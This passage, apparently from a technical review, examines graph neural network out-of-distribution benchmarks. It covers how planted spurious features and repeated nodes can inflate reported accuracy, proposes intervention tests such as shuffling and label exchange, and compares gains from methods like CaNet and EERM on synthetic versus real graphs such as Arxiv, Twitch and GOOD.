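A better experiment would keep all copies of a paper in the same part of the split, so that OOD accuracy is measured only on papers with no copy in training or validation. It would train the same architecture once with $X_1$ and $X_2$ and once with $X_1$ alone. If both models did equally well on the new papers, $X_2$ would have no visible benefit, and reliance on $X_1$ would be a reasonable explanation for the accuracy. If the model with $X_2$ did much better, the extra accuracy would have to come from label information in $X_2$.

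Removing $X_2$ without changing the split would not be enough, because the three training copies would be identical apart from their place in the split, and a model could score well by memorizing them. A model that memorized every repeated Citeseer paper and matched Kipf and Welling's 70.3% on the new ones would have an OOD accuracy of 96.3%, higher than CaNet's with either type of GNN.

The experiment would need little new work, because the code already records which nodes are in the training set and the repository of Wu, Nie and colleagues (2024) links to the datasets. The experiment would be worth repeating with several splits and random generators, since all five runs in the code use the same split and the same generated dataset.

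### CGRL: higher accuracy on the same construction

*CGRL* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) follows CaNet's construction, with six environments, real labels and the same 50/25/25 split. Like CaNet, CGRL has several branches whose contributions vary between nodes. Its loss also pulls together the representations of nodes in the same class, pushes apart those of different classes, and includes a term for reconstructing each node's neighbourhood.

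The comparison includes CIA-LRA, the alignment method of Wang and colleagues that works without environment labels. These are the OOD accuracies:

| GNN | Method | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | CaNet | 96.12% | 94.57% | 88.82% |
| GCN | CIA-LRA | 97.43% | 94.22% | 89.97% |
| GCN | CGRL | 99.14% | 97.96% | 96.90% |
| GAT | CaNet | 97.30% | 95.33% | 89.89% |
| GAT | CIA-LRA | 97.89% | 95.47% | 92.12% |
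| GAT | CGRL | 98.56% | 97.74% | 96.83% |

The averages for CaNet and all the older methods match those in the CaNet paper to the second decimal place, so Lu and colleagues probably copied them. If they generated new spurious features for their own runs, the methods in the table were not all tested on the same data. The Pubmed results for CIA-LRA are also uncertain because, according to the text, the method ran out of memory on that dataset.

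CGRL's 97.96% accuracy on Citeseer is too high to come from memorisation alone. If the split has the same 87.5% of repeated papers, the model must classify at least 84% of the new ones correctly. This accuracy doesn't necessarily come from $X_1$, even though the loss pulls nodes of the same class together. The label signal in $X_2$ is also similar for nodes of the same class, so a model can satisfy this part of the loss by using that signal and ignoring the environment's shift.

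The formulas for the two class-based terms include all nodes in each class, whereas the ordinary classification loss includes only labelled training nodes. Taken literally, the class-based formulas would use the labels of test nodes during training. This may just be loose notation, but the test accuracies are valid only if the code restricts both terms to training nodes.

Lu and colleagues also measure the mutual information between the representations and the labels during training. They call its fluctuation "Info-Jitter" and treat a high, steady value as a sign of a good representation. With a GCN on Cora, the mutual information late in training averages 2.62 for CGRL, 2.47 for ERM and 1.22 for CIA-LRA. CIA-LRA's average is less than half of ERM's, although its OOD accuracy is 23 points higher, so this average is a poor guide to performance in new environments. The average also doesn't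 show whether the information about the labels came from $X_1$ or $X_2$. X1-only accuracy would help to determine this, but the main comparison doesn't include it.

### SCL-GNN: a different construction

*SCL-GNN* also reports accuracies above 90% on Cora and Pubmed with real labels, but they aren't directly comparable with CaNet's original results. It generates two sets of spurious features with a method based on contextual stochastic block models, which are random graphs whose links and node features both depend on hidden groups. It uses only 15% of the ID nodes for training and 15% for validation, leaving 70% for testing. With a GCN, the accuracies are as follows:

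| Method | Cora ID | Cora OOD 1 | Cora OOD 2 | Pubmed ID | Pubmed OOD 1 | Pubmed OOD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR-GNN | 91.57% | 80.30% | 76.31% | 90.89% | 82.45% | 79.25% |
| EERM | 88.57% | 83.50% | 81.07% | 82.79% | 77.15% | 74.43% |
| CaNet | 96.25% | 95.14% | 93.89% | 96.13% | 90.67% | 88.49% |
| SCL-GNN | 97.14% | 95.62% | 95.03% | 97.24% | 94.16% | 91.56% |

The comparison has no ERM row and no X1-only control, so it doesn't show how much the spurious features reduce an ordinary GNN's performance or how well a model would do without them.

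The ID accuracies nevertheless suggest that the generated features contain a lot of label information. If the ID data are a single graph, SCL-GNN reaches 97% on Cora after training on about 400 papers, roughly three times as many as Kipf and Welling used to reach 81.5%. Repeated nodes couldn't explain much of the difference. Even with three pooled copies of the graph, only 28% of ID test nodes would have another copy in training, so to reach 97% the model would still need to classify 96% of the others correctly. The generated features are the most likely source of the extra accuracy. Much of their label information probably survives the shift, since SCL-GNN stays above 95% on both Cora OOD sets.

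SCL-GNN's definition of a spurious correlation is also open to question. For each node, it compares how strongly the node's representation depends statistically on the predicted class scores with how much the representation influences those scores, as measured by gradients. The loss penalises any excess of the first quantity over the second. But a spurious feature that a model relies on heavily should score high on both, so the loss could fail to penalise it. The penalty is largest for information that correlates with the prediction but has little influence on it, which is the less harmful case.

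As evidence that the method works, the paper reports that the median weight after fine-tuning is lower on spurious features than on clean ones. But a weight's effect depends on the size of the feature it multiplies. If the spurious features have larger values than the word features, as they do in the CaNet code, they could affect a model's predictions more even with smaller weights.

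## Direct tests of reliance on the planted features

Changing $X_2$ in the input of a trained model and measuring how its predictions change tests what the model uses more directly than looking at the size of its weights. Synthetic benchmarks suit this test well because the spurious features occupy known columns and anyone with the generator can compute new values for them. In the simplest version, Wu and colleagues (2022) removed $X_2$ from the input of trained models, and ERM lost much more accuracy than EERM.

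### Removing the spurious features

Wu and colleagues trained GCNs on all the features in the synthetic-label version and measured accuracy on the training graph with and without $X_2$. Removing $X_2$ lowered accuracy more for ERM than for EERM on both Cora and Amazon-Photo. They report consistent results for both datasets with SGC and GAT generators. These accuracies also appear only in plots.

The nodes, edges, labels and $X_1$ were the same in both measurements, so the drop must come from the change to $X_2$. ERM therefore used the spurious features, and label noise cannot explain this reliance because these labels contain none.

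Wu and colleagues claim that EERM relies on $X_2$ much less than ERM does, not that it ignores $X_2$. They caution that a model may not reach the ideal of using only $X_1$, because training can end in a local optimum, the data can contain noise, and $X_2$ holds information that raises training accuracy.

A smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean a model has learned more from $X_1$. Suppose removing $X_2$ lowers ERM's accuracy from 95% to 70% and EERM's from 80% to 70%. ERM relied more on $X_2$, but the two models do equally well without it, so the results should include the remaining accuracy as well as the drop. Memorisation can inflate the remaining accuracy on training nodes, so the test is worth repeating on nodes whose labels were withheld.

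### Why the replacement value matters

A trained GCN has weights for every input column, so removing $X_2$ usually means filling its columns with a constant, most simply zero. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its errors come partly from the missing label information and partly from the unfamiliar values.

The linear model shows how much the unfamiliar values can matter. Take a graph without edges, one training environment with $\epsilon = 3$, and an invariant signal $a_v$ with mean 0 and variance 1. ERM then predicts

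$$\hat{y}_v = \tfrac{1}{2}a_v + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x^2_v - 3\right),$$

where the intercept cancels the environment's shift. Setting $x^2_v$ to zero turns the prediction into $\tfrac{1}{2}a_v - 1.5$. The error is $-\tfrac{1}{2}a_v - n^1_v - 1.5$, so the risk is $0.25 + 1 + 2.25 = 3.5$. The same calculation gives ERM's risk after other changes:

| Spurious feature | ERM's risk |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.50 |
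| Replaced by its average | 1.25 |
| Shuffled among the nodes | 2.00 |
| Taken from an environment with $\epsilon = 0$ | 2.75 |
| Computed from labels of the opposite sign | 3.50 |
| Set to zero | 3.50 |

The invariant predictor has a risk of 1 in every row, and so does a model retrained on $X_1$ alone.

Setting the feature to zero raises ERM's risk by 3, and three quarters of that increase comes from the constant 1.5, which is unrelated to the labels. Replacing the feature with its average raises the risk by only 0.75. Both are reasonable ways to remove the feature, but they give very different estimates of how much the model relies on it. The ranking of two models is probably more reliable than the size of their increases in risk, because the error from the constant also grows with the weight on $X_2$.

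Batch normalisation complicates this further. The GCN of Wu and colleagues normalises each layer's outputs using averages either stored during training or recomputed on the altered graph. Stored averages leave the constant error in place, while recomputed averages remove most of it. Some error remains after recomputing in a GCN without normalised adjacency, where the error is larger at nodes with more neighbours. The same model could therefore show a large or a small drop depending on which averages are used.

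### Varying the amount of spurious content

Removal compares all of $X_2$ with none of it. *Generative Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* tests the amounts in between with its Cora-Mix dataset. In the 2022 datasets, $X_1$ and $X_2$ sit side by side, so no single number describes the strength of the shift. Cora-Mix gives them the same number of dimensions and blends them with a weight $r$, the bias ratio. The paper describes this in words, and the natural formula is

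$$X = (1-r)\,X_1 + r\,X_2.$$

Accuracy falls steeply between $r = 0$ and $r = 0.1$, and the paper concludes from this that even a small proportion of spurious features can harm all the models.

Part of that fall probably comes from the starting point. If Cora-Mix otherwise follows the 2022 recipe, its ten graphs differ only in $X_2$, so at $r = 0$ the eight test graphs are identical to the training graph and test accuracy equals training accuracy. The models first have to classify a changed graph at $r = 0.1$.

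The scale of the features could explain more of the fall. With the scales in the CaNet code, a Cora paper containing 20 dictionary words has an original feature vector of length 0.22, while a change of environment would shift its 1,433 spurious features by a distance of about 12.5. At $r = 0.1$, nominally 10% spurious content, these become 0.20 and 1.25, so the shift would be about six times the length of the paper's word vector. Cora-Mix may use other scales, but $r$ fairly measures the strength of the spurious features only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are similar in size.

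Blending also makes the task harder for a model that does not rely on $X_2$. When the features are concatenated, a model can give the spurious columns zero weight and reach its $X_1$-only accuracy however strong they are. In Cora-Mix every column contains both, so the best achievable accuracy may fall as $r$ grows. A useful control would shuffle $X_2$ among the nodes before blending, in both training and testing, so that the spurious values keep their size but lose their relation to the labels. If accuracy fell just as far, the planted correlation would not be needed to explain the fall.

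GRM's lead, which is clearest from $r = 0.5$ upwards, is better evidence than the falling curves because all the methods receive the same inputs. But the training objective may not be the only cause of that lead, since GRM adds a graph generator to the two-layer GCN that the other methods use, and the generator may help to separate blended features.

In *Environment-Aware Dynamic Graph Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment on COLLAB, an academic collaboration network that changes over time. The task is to predict future links rather than classify nodes. They computed extra features from a sample of the links at the next time step, and set the average strength of the spurious correlation to 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 in training but 0.1 in testing. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a real link above a false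 one.

| Method | Training AUC at 0.4 | Test AUC at 0.4 | Training AUC at 0.8 | Test AUC at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DySAT | 84.7% | 70.2% | 94.0% | 62.2% |
| EAGLE | 93.0% | 88.3% | 94.1% | 82.3% |
| EvoGOOD | 93.1% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 93.0% |

DySAT is an attention-based GNN without any protection against distribution shift, and EAGLE is Yuan and colleagues' method. The EvoGOOD results come from Sun, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Graph Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Non-stationary Environments*. DySAT's training and test scores move in opposite directions while the test level stays at 0.1, which is good evidence that DySAT relied more on the planted features as they became more predictive.

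### Shuffling

Shuffling $X_2$ among the nodes avoids the unfamiliar values that zeroing creates. It preserves the environment's shift, but a node's spurious features no longer match its label. *Adaptive Node Feature Selection For Graph Neural Networks* (2025) scores ordinary features in a similar way, by permuting one feature across the nodes and measuring the loss of accuracy. For planted features, it would be better to move each node's whole row of $X_2$ together, because the CaNet code spreads the label signal over all ten features and a model that lost one could still predict the label from the other nine.

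Shuffling $X_1$ and $X_2$ separately would also help explain GraphSAGE's near-perfect accuracy on synthetic labels. *On Node Features for Graph Neural Networks* (2019) found that shuffling all the features at once hurt GraphSAGE's performance more than that of the other GNNs, and attributes this to GraphSAGE's heavy reliance on node features. Separate shuffles would show whether GraphSAGE depends on a paper's words or on the planted values, which shuffling all the features together can't show.

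Message passing weakens the shuffling test. Neighbours' spurious features normally resemble one another because the generator averages labels over overlapping neighbourhoods. After shuffling, they are nearly unrelated, so a GNN that averages them produces a value close to the overall mean. With plain averaging over a node and its neighbours, one step reduces the standard deviation by a factor of about 2.2 at a typical Cora node and 5.7 at a typical Photo node. Shuffling on Photo therefore mostly removes the information in $X_2$ and adds little misleading information.

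Shuffling $X_2$ only among nodes of the same class in a trained model's input would preserve the signal for each node's own class while removing details about its particular neighbourhood. A model that fails under a full shuffle but not under this one is relying on the class signal. *Feature Distribution on Graph Topology Mediates the Effect of Graph Convolution* (2024) shuffled features this way before training new models, which kept the relation between features and labels but weakened the relation between features and graph.

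*The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News* also rewires edges at random while keeping features and labels unchanged. This can show whether a model needs the graph, but it disturbs the messages about $X_1$ as much as those about $X_2$.

### Swapping the environment or the label

An OOD test on these benchmarks already replaces $X_2$ with its values from another environment, since the test graph has the same nodes, edges, labels and $X_1$. Accuracy alone can hide the effect of this replacement. If 10% of nodes go from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, accuracy doesn't change, although a fifth of the predictions depended on the environment. Comparing each node's predictions across environments would reveal this without further training.

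An environment swap cannot detect reliance on label information that is the same in every environment. To test for that, the builder can rerun the feature generator with the wrong labels. A simple way is to exchange labels A and B throughout, while keeping the generator's weights, the environment number and the noise the same. $X_1$ then indicates the true label and $X_2$ the exchanged one. If the model's predictions switch to the exchanged label, the model relies on $X_2$.

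In the three-node graph, whose labels are A, A and B, the exchange changes the first spurious coordinate at $e = 1$ from (1.50, 1.17, 1.00) to (0.50, 0.83, 1.00). The rule that predicts A above 1.1 now predicts B for every node, so it gets nodes 1 and 2 wrong. It still gets node 3 right, because that node averages one A and one B either way and its value stays at 1.00. This correct prediction looks like reliance on $X_1$, which the rule never uses. To measure how often this happens in a real dataset, one could run the same test on a model trained only on $X_2$.

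Yuan and colleagues use a related swap to train EAGLE. They replace parts of a node's internal representation with samples from other environments and penalise differences in the resulting loss. But the method itself determines which parts count as unstable, so the swap doesn't independently test whether those parts are the spurious ones.

*SCL-GNN* uses gradients, which take less computation than these interventions. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change in a feature, which can differ greatly from the effect of replacing the feature. For example, if a model gives class A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-10x})$, where $x$ is the feature, then at $x = 1$ the probability is 0.99995 and its slope is below 0.0005. The small slope makes the feature appear almost irrelevant, but changing $x$ to $-1$ reverses the prediction.

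### Equal OOD accuracy, different reliance

Retraining on $X_1$ alone shows how accurate a model can be without the spurious features, but not which features an existing model uses. In the hypothetical results below, models P and Q have the same architecture and classify nodes into five equally common classes, but P relies on $X_1$ and Q relies on a part of $X_2$ that the environment doesn't shift.

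| Measurement | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 86% | 86% |
| OOD accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy with $X_2$ shuffled | 84% | 30% |
| Accuracy with $X_2$ from exchanged labels | 83% | 8% |
| Predictions that match the exchanged labels | 4% | 80% |
| Accuracy after retraining on $X_1$ only | 85% | 85% |

Both models match the X1-only accuracy in new environments, so this comparison alone would wrongly suggest that Q does not use $X_2$. Shuffling shows that Q relies on $X_2$, and exchanging the labels shows that Q's predictions follow $X_2$ even when $X_1$ points to a different class.

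## How the findings compare with real graphs

Swapping or shuffling $X_2$ requires knowing which features are spurious, and nobody knows that for an ordinary real graph. Researchers instead train a model on data from one place or period and test it on another. The gains in these tests are mostly smaller than those on planted features. With a GCN, CaNet beats ERM by 21.8 points on Cora with planted features, by 10.4 points on recent papers in the OGB-Arxiv citation network, and by 1.0 to 1.4 points on Twitch.

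### Four graphs with natural shifts

Wu and colleagues tested EERM on four real datasets as well as on the two synthetic ones.

| Dataset | Nodes | Links | Difference between training and test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch-Explicit | Users in seven regional networks | Mutual friendships | Region |
| Facebook-100 | Users at 14 American universities | Friendships | University |
| Elliptic | Bitcoin transactions | Payment flows | Time |
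| OGB-Arxiv | 169,343 computer-science papers | Citations | Publication year |

On Twitch, a model trained on German users has to classify users from other regions. The networks also differ in structure. The German network has about 16 links per user and the British one about 5, and the best-connected user has 3,475 links in the German network and 465 in the British one. To check that there is a shift, Wu and colleagues trained models on German users and found that they performed clearly worse on British users than on other German users. The relation between features and labels may differ between the regions, but the British network could also just be harder to classify. Training and testing a model within the British network would help to distinguish these explanations.

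Facebook-100 consists of university friendship networks from 2005. Wu and colleagues used 14 of them, ranging from 769 nodes to more than 41,000. They trained a GCN on three universities at a time and tested it on Penn, Brown and Texas. ERM's accuracy ranged from 50.2% to 56.3% on a two-class task, so the models had learned little that was useful at the new universities. The evidence for a shift is graph statistics such as size and density. Without accuracy on held-out users from the training universities, it is unclear whether the models failed because of the shift or because the features barely predict the label anywhere.

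EERM beat ERM in eight of the nine Facebook comparisons, by at most 3.6 points. The choice of training universities mattered more, changing ERM's accuracy on Texas by 6.1 points.

Elliptic is a series of 49 snapshots of Bitcoin transactions. About 20% of the transactions are labeled licit or illicit. Wu and colleagues dropped the first six snapshots, which have fewer than ten illicit transactions each, then trained on five early ones and tested on the last 33. Both ERM and EERM did much worse late in the series, after a dark market shut down. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the shutdown, which no model could have predicted from the training data.

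The shutdown may have changed what illicit transactions look like, how common they are, or both. Performance is measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of illicit transactions that a model detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. This score depends on how common illicit transactions are. Suppose a model always detects 80% of illicit transactions and wrongly flags 5% of licit ones. Its F1 score for the illicit class is 0.71 if 10% of transactions are illicit, but only 0.38 if 2% are. Averaging the F1 scores of the two classes, as the CaNet experiments do, reduces this effect, but the average in this example still falls from 0.84 to 0.67. The share of illicit transactions varies considerably between the training, validation and test snapshots, so this effect could explain part of the observed drop. Reporting the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately would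 show how much.

The OGB-Arxiv task is to assign papers to 40 subject areas. Wu and colleagues trained on papers from before 2011 and tested on three later periods, keeping the test papers out of the training graph.

| GNN | Method | 2014–2016 | 2016–2018 | 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | ERM | 42.09% | 39.92% | 36.72% |
| GraphSAGE | EERM | 41.55% | 40.36% | 38.95% |
| GPRGNN | ERM | 47.25% | 45.07% | 41.53% |
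| GPRGNN | EERM | 49.88% | 48.59% | 44.88% |

Accuracy falls as the gap in time grows, but a single accuracy per period can't separate the possible causes. Some research topics become more popular, which changes the label frequencies. The vocabulary of a subject also changes. The newest papers have had less time to collect citations, so their neighbours are mostly the papers they cite.

On a real graph, the closest equivalent of X1-only accuracy is the accuracy of a model trained on other nodes from the test environment. If that model scored 42% on papers from 2018 to 2020, ERM's 41.5% would be low because these papers are hard to classify, and methods for handling shifts would probably add little.

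### CaNet's gains on planted and natural shifts

Wu, Nie and colleagues tested CaNet on Arxiv and Twitch as well as on the citation networks with planted features. For Arxiv, they trained on data from 2005 to 2014, and for Twitch, they trained on the German, Portuguese and Russian networks. The Twitch results are AUC scores, for which guessing would give 50%. The first three columns of numbers are for a GCN.

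| Test data | ERM, ID | ERM, OOD | CaNet, OOD | CaNet's gain, GCN | CaNet's gain, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, planted features | 94.83 | 74.30 | 96.12 | 21.8 | 6.2 |
| Arxiv, 2014–2016 | 59.94 | 56.33 | 59.01 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Arxiv, 2016–2018 | 59.94 | 53.53 | 56.88 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Arxiv, 2018–2020 | 59.94 | 45.83 | 56.27 | 10.4 | 13.4 |
| Twitch, Spanish | 75.40 | 66.07 | 67.47 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
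| Twitch, French | 75.40 | 52.62 | 53.59 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Twitch, English | 75.40 | 63.15 | 64.24 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The gains on Twitch are small even though there is room for improvement. ERM scores 22.8 points lower on French users than on ID data, a larger gap than on Cora, but CaNet recovers only one of those points. On Cora, it recovers the whole gap and a little more.

With a GAT, CaNet gains more on the latest Arxiv papers than on Cora. Which dataset shows the larger gain therefore depends on the type of GNN, and planted features do not always exaggerate a method's benefit.

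The Arxiv result is better evidence for CaNet than the Cora result in one respect. Arxiv's later papers are new to the model, and their features were not computed from their labels, so neither repeated papers nor label information in $X_2$ can explain the 10.4 points.

Wu, Nie and colleagues also ran an ablation on Arxiv that is more informative than the one on Cora. They replaced the inferred environment weights with a plain average over the branches, and accuracy clearly dropped. In the GCN version, averaging turns the branches into one ordinary layer, so this comparison isolates the contribution of the inferred environments. They report the result only as a plot for one dataset, but it suggests that the gain does not come from CaNet's general architecture alone.

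On Arxiv, CaNet with a GAT is more accurate on papers from 2018 to 2020 (59.6%) than on those from 2016 to 2018 (58.5%), whereas ERM with a GAT loses 8.9 points between the same periods. CaNet's gain is puzzling because a method that relied only on stable relations might avoid a loss but has no obvious reason to improve as the gap in time grows. CaNet may improve because it predicts the subjects that became popular after 2018 more often than ERM does. Checking this would require accuracy for each subject, but the paper gives only overall accuracy.

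### Methods that edit edges

Jin and colleagues re-ran EERM on the real datasets too. This table shows EERM's score minus ERM's, in percentage points:

| GNN | Cora (synthetic) | Photo (synthetic) | Elliptic | Facebook-100 | Twitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | −4.4 | +0.3 | +3.1 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| GraphSAGE | −0.9 | +0.5 | +2.1 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| GAT | −9.8 | −0.7 | −7.2 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| GPRGNN | −4.2 | −1.1 | +2.7 | +1.4 | +1.9 |

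EERM scores higher than ERM in two of the eight synthetic comparisons but in nine of the twelve real ones. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, especially on Elliptic, where ERM with GraphSAGE has a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Still, EERM did better on the real graphs than one would expect from the synthetic results alone.

The re-run has no Arxiv results for EERM because EERM needed more than 32 GB of memory, whereas GTrans needed 3.9 GB. EERM's edge editors use a matrix with an entry for every pair of nodes, so memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. Wu and colleagues ran their larger experiments on 48 GB cards. The re-run therefore doesn't confirm their Arxiv results for EERM, but it closely matched those for ERM. Averaged over the three periods, ERM with GraphSAGE scored 39.58% in the original and 39.56% in the re-run, and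 ERM with GPRGNN scored 44.62% and 44.38%. On synthetic Cora, by contrast, two papers reported accuracies for ERM that were 23 points apart.

The effect of DropEdge also differs between the synthetic and real datasets. It lowers accuracy with every type of GNN on the synthetic datasets, but on the four real ones it raises the score in nine of 16 comparisons and never lowers it by more than 3.7 points.

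This supports the earlier explanation that EERM does badly on synthetic Cora because edge edits can make the generated labels wrong. A real paper's subject does not change if one of its citations is missing from the data. The synthetic-label version therefore penalises methods that edit edges for a reason that has little to do with spurious features and probably doesn't apply to most real graphs.

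Switching from a GCN to a GAT raises ERM's score on Elliptic by 14.5 points, from 50.9% to 65.4%. No training method in the re-run changes the score on any real dataset by that much.

### Do rankings carry over?

A benchmark with exaggerated effects could still be useful for choosing a method if it ranked the methods correctly. The CaNet paper's results allow a rough check, because eight methods have scores on Cora, Arxiv and Twitch: ERM, IRM, DeepCoral, DANN, GroupDRO, Mixup, SR-GNN and CaNet. A rank correlation compares two orderings, with 1 for identical and −1 for reversed. Calculated from the published OOD scores, the correlations with the ranking on planted-feature Cora are:

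| Real test data | GCN | GAT |
|---|---|---|
| Arxiv, 2018–2020 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Twitch, average of three regions | −0.21 | 0.12 |

The ranking of methods on Cora predicts their ranking on Arxiv well but hardly predicts their ranking on Twitch. With a GCN, Mixup comes second on Cora but second to last on Twitch. CaNet comes first on all three datasets.

The correlation with Arxiv is less useful than it looks, because the order of the methods can carry over even when the differences between them are too small to matter. With a GCN, the seven methods other than CaNet are within 0.6 points of one another on Arxiv, which is less than the variation between runs for several of them. Mixup beats ERM by 18.5 points on Cora but by only 0.3 on Arxiv.

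The results of Wu, Nie and colleagues and of Jin and colleagues refute the claim that rankings on planted features always carry over to real graphs. They can't show how often rankings carry over, because there are only a few real datasets and these differ from Cora in subject, size, performance measure and type of shift. The agreement between Arxiv and Cora could arise because both are citation networks, even if the planted shift doesn't resemble any change over time. A better experiment would add planted features to Arxiv and compare the resulting ranking with the one from the split by year. The graph, papers and original features would then be the same in both tests.

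### GOOD: shifts made by selecting nodes

Gui, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GOOD*, create distribution shifts on real graphs in a more controlled way. The benchmark has 11 datasets, five of them for node classification. For each dataset, they choose one or two properties, called domains, along which the data will shift. Each of the 17 resulting dataset-domain pairs has covariate-shift, concept-shift and no-shift versions, which makes 51 splits.

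To make a covariate split of a real dataset, Gui and colleagues sort the nodes by the chosen property and put different ranges of values in the training, validation and test data. In the citation networks, for example, they can train on papers in one range of citation counts and test on papers in another.

Concept splits select nodes by property and label together. For illustration, suppose there are 4,000 papers, with 1,000 for each combination of few or many citations and subject group 0 or 1. The training data include 80% of the papers with few citations in group 0 and of those with many citations in group 1, but only 20% of the others. Among papers with few citations, 800 out of 1,000 belong to group 0 in the training data, compared with 200 out of 1,000 in the papers left for testing. The correlation between citations and subject reverses, as the correlation between colour and label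 does in Colored MNIST, although every paper keeps its features, links and label. Gui and colleagues likewise divide the labels into two groups, because setting a separate probability for each of the 70 classes in their version of Cora would be difficult.

This method lets the experimenter control one correlation in real data, but the experimenter still can't tell which of the other features are invariant. Highly cited papers may also be older or use different words, and selecting by citation count changes the distribution of those features too.

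A covariate split can also contain some concept shift. Selecting by a property leaves $P(Y \mid X)$ unchanged if the model's input determines that property, as the graph determines a paper's number of links. But publication year isn't part of the input in Arxiv, so sorting papers by year can change the relation between the input and the label. For example, a word that indicated one subject in 2008 may indicate another in 2018. Gui and colleagues argue that in theory covariate splits contain no concept shift, but they assume that the property is independent of the label. Year and label aren't independent in Arxiv, because the popularity of subjects changes over time.

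GOOD-CBAS is the only synthetic dataset among the five for node classification. Its graph has 700 nodes, whose labels depend on their position in the structure and whose features are colours. Under covariate shift, the test nodes have colours that don't occur in training. Under concept shift, colour is correlated with the label, but the correlation differs between training and testing. Like the planted-feature datasets, GOOD-CBAS has a known spurious feature, but its invariant information is in the edges instead of in $X_1$, and no random GNN mixes the labels of neighbouring nodes into the colours.

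Gui and colleagues found that models performed significantly worse on OOD than on ID data in every split with a shift. The methods designed to prevent this helped little. GroupDRO had the best result most often, but on only 8 of the 34 splits with a shift, and VREx was best on 7. IRM performed much like ERM. Gui and colleagues conclude that current methods can improve generalisation, but not significantly. They tried three to eight settings for each of these methods on each split and kept the one with the best validation score, so a lack of tuning is unlikely to fully explain the small gains.

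### The same methods on real Cora

Wang and colleagues used GOOD to compare CIA-LRA with other methods, including CaNet. Their results can be compared more closely with the planted-feature results because both include Cora. The table below shows the methods' gains over ERM with a GCN, in percentage points. The middle column comes from the CaNet paper, except for CIA-LRA, whose accuracy Lu and colleagues reported. Gui and colleagues reported the EERM results on GOOD-Cora.

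| Method | Cora with planted features | GOOD-Cora, range over four splits |
|---|---|---|
| CIA-LRA | +23.1 | +0.8 to +3.5 |
| CaNet | +21.8 | −0.1 to +1.6 |
| Mixup | +18.5 | +0.1 to +3.4 |
| EERM | +8.7 | −2.8 to +1.1 |
| SR-GNN | +7.6 | −0.3 to +1.4 |
| IRM | −0.1 | 0.0 to +1.0 |

Methods that gained around 20 points on planted spurious features gain at most 3.5 on the real-graph splits. CaNet loses almost all of its advantage, and with a GAT it does slightly worse than ERM on three of the four splits. The results for IRM are the most consistent between synthetic and real graphs, since it makes little difference on either.

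GOOD-Cora has 19,793 papers and 70 classes, about seven times as many papers and ten times as many classes as the version of Cora in the CaNet experiments. The GNNs and their settings also differ, and CaNet might do better on GOOD with more tuning. These differences could explain part of the contrast in gains. But GOOD-Cora also lacks the repeated papers and the label information in $X_2$ that can raise accuracy on the planted version, so gains on GOOD-Cora should be smaller if those two factors mattered.

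CaNet's large gain on Arxiv remains unconfirmed. Wang and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried CaNet on that dataset.

EERM does very badly on GOOD-CBAS, scoring 40.5% with a GCN under covariate shift, compared with 78.6% for ERM. The labels depend on the graph's structure, so adding and deleting edges can destroy the information that determines them, as in the synthetic-label version of Cora. With a GAT, EERM also scores 1.2 to 13.3 points below ERM on the GOOD-Cora splits, so its better results on real graphs in the re-run by Jin and colleagues don't hold generally.

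### Averages that mix real and synthetic data

The averages that Wang and colleagues give as evidence that IRM and VREx fail on graphs cover six splits for each type of shift: two each from Arxiv and Cora, and one each from GOOD-CBAS and WebKB, a set of university web pages. Five of the six are real. Leaving out GOOD-CBAS gives the following accuracies with a GAT:

| Method | Covariate, all six | Covariate, real five | Concept, all six | Concept, real five |
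|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.74% | 56.24% | 59.57% | 56.58% |
| IRM | 57.59% | 56.05% | 59.46% | 56.69% |
| VREx | 58.46% | 56.82% | 59.83% | 57.08% |
| CIA-LRA | 61.94% | 59.28% | 63.03% | 59.96% |

IRM and VREx stay within 0.6 points of ERM on the real splits, so the conclusion about them doesn't depend on the synthetic dataset. CIA-LRA's lead over ERM under covariate shift falls from 4.2 points on the synthetic dataset to 3.0 on the real splits, but its lead under concept shift barely changes.

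GOOD-CBAS affects the first of these averages so much because an average over splits gives every dataset the same weight, whatever its size. GOOD-CBAS's covariate test set has 70 nodes, so CIA-LRA's 10-point lead there is seven nodes. WebKB's test sets have 126 and 109 nodes. Arxiv has 20,000 to 52,000 test papers in each split, and CIA-LRA leads there by 0.3 to 0.7 points.

The best evidence for CIA-LRA on real data comes from GOOD-Cora, where it beats ERM with a GAT by 2.7 to 5.7 points on test sets of more than 3,000 papers. The standard deviations are below 0.4 points. These gains are large enough to be useful, though well below the 23-point gain on planted features with a GCN.

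### Changes in graph structure

All environments in the planted-feature datasets have the same edges, so these datasets can't test how a method performs when the graph structure changes. Real environments often differ in structure, as they do in the Twitch and Facebook networks.

Wang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error in a new environment. One part of the bound grows with the change in spurious features, and another grows with differences in which other classes a node's neighbours belong to. Planting new values of $X_2$ affects the first part but can't affect the second. A method could therefore do well on planted features and still be vulnerable to differences in neighbours' classes.

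The covariate splits in GOOD suggest that structure matters in real graphs. With ERM and a GAT, accuracy on Arxiv is 59.1% when the data is split by number of links and 71.5% when it is split by year. On Cora, accuracy is 55.3% for the split by number of links and 63.8% for a split based on the words in a paper. The results with a GCN are similar. Part of the difference could come from the test papers, because a GNN has less information about a paper with few links. Comparing the accuracy on each split with that of a model trained on papers from the same range as the test papers would show how much the change in structure lowers accuracy.

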